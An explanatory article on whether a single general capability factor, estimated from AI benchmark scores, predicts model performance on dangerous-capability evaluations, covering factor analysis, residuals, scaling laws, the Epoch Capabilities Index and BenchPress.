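# Does one general capability factor predict how AI models perform on dangerous-capability tasks?

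## What would it mean for one factor to predict dangerous capabilities?

A general capability factor is a single number, estimated for each AI model, that accounts for what its scores on many tests have in common. Researchers can estimate one because models that do well on one public test tend to do well on most others. AI developers and governments also test separately whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or manipulate people on a large scale. If the general factor closely predicted the results of these specialist tests, much of that testing would be redundant, but if the prediction were loose, a model could have unremarkable scores on ordinary tests and still be dangerous in one respect.

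A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for instance, consists of 8,500 school arithmetic problems. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reproduces one that asks how much each boy gets if a family has 180 children, with five boys for every seven girls, and the boys share $3,900. The correct answer is $52.

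A dangerous-capability task works much the same way, except that it tests an ability that could help cause large-scale harm. The task itself can be harmless. Many cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a short string of text inside a deliberately flawed practice program and the model scores if it retrieves the string. The skill needed to retrieve it could also work on real software.

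Both kinds of test produce scores, so their results can go into the same table, called a score matrix. It has one row per model and one column per benchmark, and a cell is empty if nobody has run that test on that model. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) assembles a matrix of 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 42% of its cells are filled, largely because the newest models have no results on the old benchmarks and the newest benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out. The analyses below all summarise the columns of such a matrix.

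### From a table of scores to a single factor

A correlation measures how closely two columns move together. Take each model's distance from the average on both tests, call these distances x and y, and compute

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

The correlation, r, lies between −1 and 1. Suppose three models score 40, 50 and 60 on one test and 30, 50 and 40 on another. Their differences from the average are −10, 0 and 10 on the first test and −10, 10 and 0 on the second, so r = 100/200 = 0.5. When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, the set has a positive manifold.

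A principal component combines a model's test scores into one number, a weighted sum. The first component uses the weights that capture as much of the variation in scores among models as possible. Its "variance explained" is the share of that variation it captures.

The arithmetic is easiest when k tests all correlate with one another at the same r. Rescale each test so that its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals 1. The total variance is then k. No test differs from the rest, so the best weighted sum treats them equally. With a weight of 1/√k on each test, the variance of the sum comes to 1 + (k − 1)r: the 1 reflects each test's own variance, and the (k − 1)r its overlap with the k − 1 others. Dividing by the total gives

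share explained by the first component = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of five tests correlates at r = 0.8, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.8)/5, or 84%, of the variance in the standardized scores. The other four components explain 4% each.

That percentage depends partly on the number of tests. With five uncorrelated tests, the first component would still account for 20% of the variance, because all five components share it equally. Using fewer tests also inflates the figure. If every pair of tests correlates at r = 0.5, the first component's share is 60% with five tests and 52.5% with twenty. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, as they always do in practice, putting their average into the formula gives the lowest value the true share could take.

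Factor analysis starts from a different assumption, namely that each score is the sum of a part that all the tests share and a part peculiar to the one test. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of how AI benchmarks relate to one another, sets out the single-factor version of this model for individual test items. In simplified form it is

score = loading × general factor + residual

A test's loading is the strength of the link between the test and the factor. With one factor and rescaled scores, it is the correlation between the two. A model's residual on a test is its actual score minus the score its general capability predicts.

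Components and factors give similar answers, but the component always explains somewhat more of the variance because it includes some of the variance specific to each test. In the five-test example, the factor explains 80% of the variance (equal to r) and the component explains 84%. The gap was much wider in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, which analysed British volunteers' scores on four mental tests and found a first component that explained 55% of the variance and a general factor that explained 40%. Four tests that all correlate at 0.4 would give exactly those two figures.

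The Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a textbook chapter on psychological measurement, builds six artificial tests with known loadings on one factor, from 0.9 down to 0.4. Factor analysis recovers all six loadings. The first principal component instead gives the weakest test a loading of 0.50, which raises the share of that test's variance it appears to have in common with the others from 16% to 25%. So if an analyst adds a dangerous-capability test that is only weakly related to general capability, and then extracts a component from the whole battery, that test will look more closely related to general capability than it is.

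### What the factor leaves unexplained

The square of a test's correlation with the factor is the share of the test's variance that the factor explains. For principal components, this is because the squared correlations between one test and all the components add up to 1, as lecture notes from the University of Toronto show. The factor therefore leaves 1 − r² of the test's variance unexplained, where r is the test's correlation with the factor.

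The square root of that remainder is the typical size of a residual, in units of the spread among models on the task.

| Correlation with the factor | Variance explained | Variance unexplained | Typical residual, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 10% | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 19% | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 36% | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 51% | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 75% | 0.87 |

The values in the last column fall slowly as the correlation rises. Even at a correlation of 0.90, predictions miss by nearly half of the ordinary spread among models.

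### The human precedent

These methods come from the study of human ability. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared preparatory-school boys' standing in classics, French, English, mathematics and music with their ability to tell two musical pitches apart. All fifteen correlations among these six measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and pitch to 0.83 between classics and French. They average 0.61, so by the formula above a first component would explain at least 68% of the variance. The sample was tiny (33 boys at most), but the pattern has held up. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation across a wide range of human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, and *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) reports that the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance.

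Spearman used the same squaring rule. After correcting for measurement error, he estimated the correlation between musical ability and general intelligence at 0.70, which means they share 49% of the variance in musical ability and the other 51% is specific to music. He also noted that the best musician in the school was far from ranking high intellectually. That boy's musical ability was well above what his general intelligence would predict, so he had a large residual, which is compatible with a strong correlation across the whole school.

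A residual need not reflect a special ability, though, because it also contains measurement error. Spearman showed how large this effect can be by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target and recording which bands they hit. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52, which by the squaring rule leaves 73% of the variance unexplained. But the man's repeated attempts correlated with one another at 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) to correct for this inconsistency gives almost exactly 1, so measurement error accounted for essentially all of the unexplained variance. A short or erratic hazard test can look independent of general capability for the same reason.

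Tests of the same subject can also share something that the general factor doesn't explain. Spearman compared two Latin exercises with two French ones and found that what the Latin pair had in common overlapped by 74% with what the French pair had in common. The other 26% was specific to Latin or to French. Several virology tests might likewise share something that neither general capability nor chance explains, and we couldn't detect it with only one virology test.

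### Three claims that often run together

Saying that dangerous capabilities "follow" general capability can mean any of the following:

1. Ordinary benchmarks share one dimension.
2. Dangerous-capability tasks fall on that dimension.
3. What remains after allowing for general capability is too small to matter to a decision.

Analysts can check whether ordinary benchmarks share a dimension without running any hazard tests. Early evidence suggests that they do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.73 between tests in Ilić and Gignac's data, which cover 591 language models and twelve tests. This is well above the human figure. It doesn't show whether a virology or hacking test would fall on the same dimension, because a dimension estimated from tests of arithmetic, reading and general knowledge gives no information about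 tests that weren't included.

Placing dangerous-capability tasks on the dimension requires running them on many models and comparing the results with the general factor. A positive correlation is very weak evidence that the factor predicts a task. As *What Can We Learn from “Not Much More than g”?* points out about human tests, when all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another (a positive manifold), each must also correlate positively with the first component. The size of the correlation is what matters, preferably with a factor estimated without the task in question. *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covers 421 model configurations, leaves out each benchmark it tries to predict when it estimates its factors. Its benchmarks measure economically useful work, and on them the tests of structure and the tests of prediction give different results. So a clear factor structure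 does not guarantee good predictions, and the two need separate tests.

Even a good prediction would not establish a common cause. Krakauer distinguishes a general factor that is a statistical regularity from one that is a real capacity producing the scores. Conway and colleagues note that positive correlations among tests fit equally well with one general ability or many overlapping processes. Spearman left the question open, writing of one fundamental function "or group of functions". The distinction matters little for forecasting the next model's performance, as long as that model resembles the previous ones. The forecast becomes less reliable when a developer changes the training in a way that shifts one ability but not the others, which a correlation cannot rule out.

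Whether the variance that the general factor leaves unexplained is small enough to ignore depends on the decision as well as the statistics. Suppose models' scores on a hazard test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and a correlation of 0.90 with the general factor. Predictions based on the factor will then have errors with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. Suppose also that a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores 60% or more, and that the factor predicts a score of 55% for a new model. If the errors are normally distributed, the new model has roughly a 22% chance of scoring at least 60%, even though the factor explains 81% of the variance.

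Running the test would remove only part of that uncertainty. On a 100-question test, chance alone can shift the score of a model with a true success rate of 55% by about five points, so much of the 6.5-point miss may be noise that a single run won't remove. How much a hazard test adds to a prediction from general capability (its incremental validity) therefore depends on the test's reliability as well as the size of the observed residuals. A 22% chance of misplacing a model is probably tolerable for a researcher choosing which of forty models to examine first, but I think most people would agree that a developer about to release that model without safeguards should not accept the same odds.

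## How many separate abilities do ordinary benchmark scores reveal?

Published answers range from one to eight. The studies covered different models and tests, but much of the disagreement comes from their different rules for counting abilities. Almost all of the data show one large shared dimension. The studies differ on how much structure remains after accounting for it.

### Rules for counting factors

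A table with k tests yields k principal components, each capturing no more variance than the one before, so the analyst has to decide which components reflect abilities and which reflect noise. Analysts usually judge a component by its eigenvalue, the variance it captures in units of one test's variance. In the earlier example of five tests that all correlate at 0.8, the first component has an eigenvalue of 4.2 and the other four have 0.2 each.

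Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because a component below that explains less variance than a single test. Some analysts instead draw a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and keep the components before the curve flattens. The Hull method stops adding factors when another one would improve the fit too little to justify the extra complexity. Parallel analysis generates random tables of the same size, in which any correlation between tests is due to chance, and keeps only the components with larger eigenvalues than their random counterparts.

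The choice between Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis matters most when there are few models. Random scores for 60 models on 44 tests would typically give a largest eigenvalue of a little over 3, because with so few models some tests correlate by chance. Kaiser's rule would find more than a dozen factors in such a table, while parallel analysis would usually find none.

### The early studies

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues ran what they believed was the first factor analysis of language models. They used scores for 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public suite of language tests. The models, GPT-3 and its contemporaries, are long obsolete. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The Hull method and a Bayesian analysis, which copes better with small samples, both indicated three factors. They labelled these comprehension,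 reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), and together the three explained 82% of the variance.

One result suggests that these factors were more than statistical noise. Models given extra training in following requests (instruction tuning) tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). The lower language modelling scores make sense because instruction tuning moves a model away from plain text prediction.

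But the sample was very small and the fit was poor, at 0.70 on an index where 0.95 is the usual standard. The published factor scores also depended heavily on a few models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT were so far ahead on reasoning that they accounted for 78% of the variation in that factor's scores. A single small model, text-ada-001, accounted for 56% of the variation in language modelling. Another set of 29 models could easily have produced a different set of three factors.

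*Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) is the preprint of a study whose two versions later papers often mix up. It used all 1,232 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. It started with 60 subtests and dropped those on which too many models scored close to guessing, which left 22. Of these, 19 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. One factor explained 85% of the variance. A second dataset, with 88 models and the ten tests of GLUE, an older language-understanding benchmark, gave the same result.

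The preprint also reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the general factors from two separate sets of ten subtests, across 100 random draws. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the subtests were sections of the same exam.

For the final version, Ilić and Gignac (2024) changed the models, the tests and the method. They removed 85% of the 3,862 available models to eliminate near-copies, leaving 591. The twelve tests included several on mathematics. They expected four abilities (reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics) beneath a general one, but that statistical model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then pointed to one factor, but a one-factor model did not fit well either.

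They settled on a bifactor model, in which a test can draw on the general factor and also on a narrower factor that only some tests share:

score = a × general factor + b × group factor + residual

Here a and b are the test's loadings on the general and group factors, which are uncorrelated with each other. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and the average loading on it was 0.81. Reading and knowledge tests also shared a group factor, with an average loading of 0.50. Model size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), correlated at 0.54 with the general factor but only 0.11 with the group factor.

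The figure to cite for the published article is 65.6%, since the 85% figure comes from the preprint. The later study had more varied tests and fewer duplicate models, and its bifactor model assigned some of the shared variance to the group factor, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the general factor weakened.

### Larger and newer tables

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran 60 models on 44 tasks and arrived at eight factors, including everyday language understanding, document reading, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They chose the number of factors by combining Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. The tasks ranged from classifying film reviews to summarising long documents, and another language model graded the free-text answers.

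Kaiser's rule can find many factors in noise, so the evidence for multiple factors comes mostly from the robustness checks. All eight factors reappeared when the researchers removed a random 30% of the models, and the structure barely changed when they left out any one task. When they extracted only six or seven factors, some of the eight merged or disappeared. Pure noise would not produce these results, so the table contains more than one dimension.

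Some of the eight factors are weakly supported. The factor for social and ethical judgement has no loading above 0.38, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in any task. On the factor for truthful instruction-following, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro is 5.2 standard deviations above the average, and that one score accounts for about 45% of the variation among the 60 models. The factors also described newer models less well. When Maimon and colleagues fitted them to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones, the error rose from 0.10 to between 0.32 and 0.42. They interpret this as movement within the same structure, but an error three or four times as large could also reflect abilities that the older models did not reveal.

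In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed 156 models' scores on ten standard benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so each shared at least 58% of its variance with the factor.

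Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. It used rank correlations, which compare the models' order and ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Squaring the last two figures gives 62% shared variance within a category and 46% across categories, so most of the overlap remains when the subject changes.

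Greg Burnham, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), also for Epoch, looked for whatever was left after the main dimension. The logic of his analysis runs as follows:

1. Find the first principal component of the score matrix. Burnham reads it as general capability, and it captures about half the variance.
2. Set aside everything the first component accounts for, and find the weighted sum that captures the most of what remains. The result is a second component that is uncorrelated with the first.
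3. Ask whether the second component is larger than chance would produce. Here it is borderline.
4. Look at the weights to see what it measures. Agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using software tools, fall at one end, and vision and mathematics fall at the other.
5. Look at which models score high on it. They are mostly Anthropic's Claude models, hence the title.

A model with a high score on the second component is better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its general capability would suggest. The component might reflect an ability that varies among models from all companies, or it might equally reflect one company's training priorities. Because the component is only borderline, we can't tell which explanation is right.

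### Why the counts differ

The results look much more alike once we express them in the same terms. With the formula given earlier, we can calculate the first component's minimum share from just the number of tests and their average correlation.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Reported result | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors, 82% together | At least 58% |
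| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | 0.84 | One factor, 85% | At least 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | General factor, 66%, plus a group factor | At least 75% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Not stated | One factor, 75% | At least 75% |

The data behind the "three-factor" result also have a first component that explains at least 58% of the variance. The published figure of 66% and the newer figure of 75% come from tables with about the same amount of overlap, even though the two figures seem to disagree.

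Rotation hides the shared dimension in some studies. When an analysis yields several factors, the analyst can rotate their axes to make the factors easier to interpret without changing how well they fit the data. Burnell and colleagues used a rotation that lets factors correlate, and found a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning. Maimon and colleagues used varimax, which keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each test towards only a few of them. Varimax therefore spreads a general factor across several others, which is why Ilić avoided it. The eight factors Maimon and colleagues found are not evidence against a general factor, because varimax could not have shown one.

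The same study contains a hint of a general factor. Maimon and colleagues compared their results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ranking. The plain average of all the task scores, a crude measure of general capability, had a higher correlation of about 0.86.

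The number of abilities found also depends on whether researchers use components or factors. Because components include test-specific variance, one unusual test can produce its own component. When Maimon and colleagues repeated their analysis with components, several of the components each mostly reflected a single task. Counting those as abilities gives a higher number than requiring scores on several tests to move together.

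Missing scores can make a benchmark table look more or less one-dimensional than it is, depending on how the gaps are filled. The simplest method is to fill each gap with the benchmark's average, but this moves models' scores toward the average and weakens the correlations between benchmarks. If only 42% of the cells are full, as in Krakauer's table, and the gaps are random, a true correlation of 0.73 would shrink to about 0.31. Filling the gaps with predictions from a one-factor model has the opposite effect, because the predictions fit that model exactly and real scores would not.

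Epoch's two results appear to conflict. If the first component explains only half the variance of standardized scores, the average correlation between benchmarks must be below 0.5, yet the median rank correlation was 0.73. One possible reason is that a correlation between two benchmarks needs only the models tested on both, whereas calculating components requires a score for every model on every benchmark. Differences in the benchmarks included, and between ranks and scores, could also contribute.

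Finally, Ilić and Gignac note that their narrow selection of tests, which left out spatial ability, short-term memory and processing speed, may have inflated the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues tried to widen the range by adapting three psychological tests for language models. Across ten models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of standard benchmarks, but one part of it, a set of visual pattern puzzles, had a correlation of only 0.09. Because the puzzle result comes from ten models at most, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result is a reason to test more widely, but it is too uncertain to show that the puzzles measure a separate ability.

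### Common ground, and the missing hazard tests

All of these studies find heavy overlap among benchmarks. Forecasting methods such as BenchPress and observational scaling laws use this overlap to predict unmeasured scores. There is less agreement about its cause. Burnham considers both a "deep" and a "contingent" explanation, and Krakauer examines how the pattern changes over time.

The first dimension is well established, but studies agree much less about the second. It separates next-word prediction from reasoning in one study, reading and knowledge from mathematics in another, and agentic work from vision and mathematics in a third. Because the studies used different tests, their findings neither contradict nor replicate one another, and the dimensions after the first remain provisional.

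The factor analyses include almost no tests of dangerous capabilities. The closest are two MMLU subtests in Ilić's preprint, virology and computer security. Their loadings on the general factor were 0.95 and 0.96, so the factor explained at least 90% of the variance in each. But these are multiple-choice questions about textbook knowledge, and passing them does not show that a model can rescue a failed experiment or break into a server. The published version left out virology and combined computer security with marketing and general trivia in a composite. Burnell and colleagues included tests of social bias, of recognising toxic comments and of repeating common misconceptions, and Maimon and colleagues also used these among the tasks that define their factors. These tests are relevant to safety, but none measures an ability to cause large-scale harm.

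Adding one hazard test to such a table would not fill the gap, because the rules for counting components are designed to exclude a test that is uncorrelated with the others. Such a test forms its own component with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and Kaiser's rule counts only components with eigenvalues above 1. In a table of 44 tests, that component would account for only 2.3% of the variance.

In the preprint, TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, had a loading of only 0.57 on the general factor, which left 68% of its variance unexplained. Parallel analysis suggested a second factor, which was the main factor for TruthfulQA and for no other test. Ilić dropped it because it raised the variance explained only from 85.4% to 87%. That was reasonable for summarising the whole table, but a dangerous ability that only one test measured would produce the same pattern, and the only way to notice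 it would be to examine that test's residuals.

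## How is a score on a new task predicted from general capability?

To examine a hazard test's residuals, we first need a way to predict its scores. The three main methods are observational scaling laws, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and BenchPress. Each describes a model with a few numbers estimated from tests the model has already taken, then uses them to predict its score on another test.

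The conversion relies on an S-shaped logistic curve, because a straight line would sooner or later predict scores below 0% or above 100%:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The curve gives 50% when z is 0, 88% when z is 2 and 12% when z is −2. Its inverse, the logit, turns a score p back into z:

z = ln(p / (1 − p))

### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law relates a model's performance to its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Such laws work well within a model family, a set of models that one developer trains in the same way at different sizes. They work badly across families, because some developers get much more ability out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, got around this by replacing compute with benchmark scores. Their method has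 four steps:

1. Collect scores on standard benchmarks. They used 77 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) from 21 families, and eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. Fewer than 1% of the scores were missing.
2. Extract the principal components. The first explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.
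3. Check the components against compute. Within a family, each component S should follow a straight line, S = θ × log(compute) + ν, where θ and ν differ between families. For the first component, this line explained more than 90% of the variation within each family.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the target task, using the same β and α for every family: expected score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α).

The prediction in step 4 needs only benchmark scores, so it also works for models like GPT-4, whose developer has not disclosed its training compute. Step 3 supports the idea that the components measure something models gain from larger-scale training. It also lets Ruan and colleagues express any model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model, from Meta's 2023 family, would need to match it.

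The top three of eight components always explain at least 37.5% of the variance, so the 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds. Predictions for models left out of the fitting are better evidence. Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of the other 30. Earlier researchers had called some of the tasks, such as unscrambling words, "emergent" because performance seemed to jump suddenly from chance to competence. Curves based on benchmark scores predicted the stronger models' scores with much smaller errors than curves based on training compute. For two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues made the test harder by lowering the compute cut-off and removing GSM8K from the inputs. GSM8K is a benchmark of school arithmetic, so including it would have made the prediction trivial.

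They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including the far larger Llama 3.1-405B. The predictions remained accurate. This is their most persuasive test, because they could not have fitted the curves to models that had not yet come out.

The test closest to dangerous capabilities is much weaker. Ruan and colleagues predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agentic tasks. To test the predictions, they held out the top 10% of models, which meant GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate, but results for one or two models are very little evidence.

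The agent results also depended heavily on HumanEval, a programming test, so a model's coding ability provided information that its overall level did not. Three components gave the best predictions in most of the experiments. The success of observational scaling laws therefore shows that a few dimensions together predict new tasks well, but not that a single dimension does.

Applying the method to a new hazard test requires testing only a few models. In one experiment, twelve well-chosen models produced nearly the same curves as all 47, so a laboratory could run its test on a dozen freely available models and extrapolate to stronger ones. But some of those models must score above the floor, because if all twelve score zero, the data don't show where the curve begins to rise.

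### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI describes each model with a single number, which makes it the closest of the three methods to a general capability factor. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and Epoch AI gives the formula as

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model is expected to score 50%. The slope α measures how sharply scores rise around that point. With a slope of 0.1, each extra ECI point adds about 2.5 percentage points near the middle of the curve and much less near the ends.

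Epoch estimates every C, D and α together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. An edition from late 2025 used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks, about 20% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. The missing scores don't need to be filled in, because two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs.

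For example, Epoch's published table has a GSM8K score for Llama 2-7B (17%) but not for GPT-5. It has a score for GPT-5 (25%) but not for Llama 2-7B on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Other results link the two models. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K but only 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice competition exam, so the exam is much harder. GPT-5 scored 87% on the exam, which links the exam to FrontierMath. Combining many such links places Llama 2-7B at 98 and GPT-5 at 150 on the same scale.

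The formula alone does not determine that scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale therefore needs two fixed points, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum, and a 10-point gain should in theory mean the same amount of progress anywhere on it.

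Values can shift when Epoch adds new results and refits its statistical model. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of about 144 in the late-2025 table and 147 in a later one. Anyone calculating a residual should take the AI model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty from the same edition.

Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model an ECI, and it warns that highly specialised models can receive a low ECI despite being very capable in their own field. This exception is important for dangerous capabilities because a model trained mainly on biology could have an unremarkable ECI but score far higher on a virology test than its ECI predicts.

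Epoch's domain-specific indices show such gaps directly. If a model has a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it does as well in mathematics as we would expect from a general-purpose model with an ECI of 160. But the benchmarks in the mathematics index also count towards the general one, so strong mathematics results raise both numbers and shrink the gap. The same problem affects any residual on a test that helped determine the model's ECI. Epoch's cyber index is less affected because it includes many tests from outside the general index.

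*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) extends the model beyond one number by estimating separate values for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic ability, and older question-answering tests.

### Converting a residual into months

Suppose a hazard test has a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 150, and a new model has an ECI of 155. The expected score is

σ(0.1 × (155 − 150)) = σ(0.5) = 62%

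The model actually scores 75%. To find the capability that would normally produce this score, we run the formula backwards:

C = 150 + ln(0.75 / 0.25) / 0.1 = 161

The model therefore performs about 6 ECI points above its general level on this test. We convert those points into time by dividing by the rate at which the best available models improve. Epoch AI estimates that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, six points is about 5.1 months of progress. The slightly older estimate of 15 points a year gives 4.8 months. Epoch reports a rate of 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning, which would make the same gap equal to a year of progress.

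If the model leads the field in general capability, its score on the hazard test is roughly what we would have expected from the leading model five months later. For a weaker model, five months is only a convenient way to express how far its score exceeds the prediction, because models at or above its level may already exist.

The same number of percentage points can represent very different amounts of time:

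| Observed score | Matching capability | Residual in ECI points | Residual in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | −5 | −4 |
| 62% | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 161 | +6 | +5 |
| 90% | 172 | +17 | +15 |
| 95% | 179 | +24 | +21 |

Moving from 90% to 95% represents more than six months of progress, while moving from 50% to 55% represents less than two. Near the top of the curve, a few lucky answers or faulty questions can therefore look like half a year of progress. The conversion also depends on the benchmark's slope. If the slope were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the difference between 62% and 75% would be only 3 points on the capability scale, or two and a half months.

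Even in the middle of the curve, the estimate is imprecise. If the test has 100 questions, the 75% score has a standard error of about 4.3 percentage points from chance alone, which is 2.3 ECI points on this curve. The ECI is also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and most other recent models have intervals three to five points wide. Given both sources of error, the 6-point residual could plausibly be from about 2 to 10 points, or one and a half to nine months. Allowing for error in the benchmark's slope and difficulty would widen that range.

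Residuals of about this size occur on ordinary benchmarks. Six models in Epoch's late-2025 table have an ECI between 136.2 and 136.5, but their scores on OTIS Mock AIME range from 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 51% for a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (7%) and GPT-5 (87%) imply a slope of roughly 0.22 for this test. By that estimate, the highest and lowest of the six are nearly 6 ECI points apart in competition mathematics, or about five months of progress, despite having nearly the same general capability.

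The gap is even larger between Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model from 2024, and Falcon-180B, a much larger model from 2023. Both have an ECI of about 114, but they scored 84% and 54% on the maths benchmark GSM8K. The coding model may be better at arithmetic, or it may have had more practice on similar questions. Epoch notes some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. Either explanation would produce the same residual, so finding the cause requires other evidence, such as scores on a fresh set of questions.

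The ECI approach suits hazard tests because it needs only a fitted curve for the test and an ECI for each model. Forecasters have used general capability this way to predict scores on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

### BenchPress

BenchPress predicts the missing scores in a partly filled table of models and benchmarks, much as a film service predicts how a viewer would rate films they haven't seen. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, filling 2,604 of the table's 11,172 cells (23.3%). Most of the scores come from developers' own publications, and the testing conditions vary.

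BenchPress first converts percentage scores to logits and puts every benchmark on a common scale. It then predicts each missing value as

overall mean + model offset + benchmark offset + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

The model offset reflects how strong the model is on average. The last two terms are corrections, in which u₁ and u₂ are the model's positions on two factors and v₁ and v₂ are the benchmark's loadings on them. BenchPress fits these values to the known scores, with a penalty on large values to avoid overfitting sparse data, and then converts the result back into an ordinary score. Each model therefore has three numbers, an offset and two factor positions, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the table as two-dimensional.

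Their evidence for two dimensions comes partly from a simpler method without the offsets, which predicted hidden scores best with two factors. When they held out the newest 17 models, two factors still predicted best on the logit scale, but one, two and three factors did about equally well on raw scores. They also analyzed small parts of the table that had no missing scores. For 42 models on four benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance and the first two explained 98%. For 11 models on seven benchmarks, the figures were 78% and 91%. These parts all have one dominant component, but they contain too few benchmarks or too few models to determine the number of dimensions.

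That component looks like general capability. All 133 benchmarks load on it in the same direction, and 131 correlate positively with it when the calculation uses only scores that developers and testers reported. The second factor has long documents and coding at one end and web research and competition mathematics at the other. Burnham's second component put agentic work and mathematics at opposite ends, so the second dimension again differs between analyses.

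Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress by repeatedly hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. Guessing each benchmark's average gave an error of about 10 points, and a crude adjustment for the model's overall strength reduced this to about 8. BenchPress improves on the crude adjustment partly by adding factors and partly by weighting the evidence better, so we can't tell from this comparison how well a good one-factor method would do.

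The median prediction error is 4.6 points, but some errors are much larger. The 90% prediction intervals are 27 points wide on average, so a model with a predicted score of 55% could easily score 45% or 65%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also report an error of 3.93 points when BenchPress is given only five scores per model. The five benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles). A cheaper set gives an error of 4.55 points. Both figures understate the error because the calculation counts the five revealed scores as predictions with zero error, and these could make up as much as 16% of the total. They also chose the five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error, and they say the result does not estimate how well this set would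 work elsewhere.

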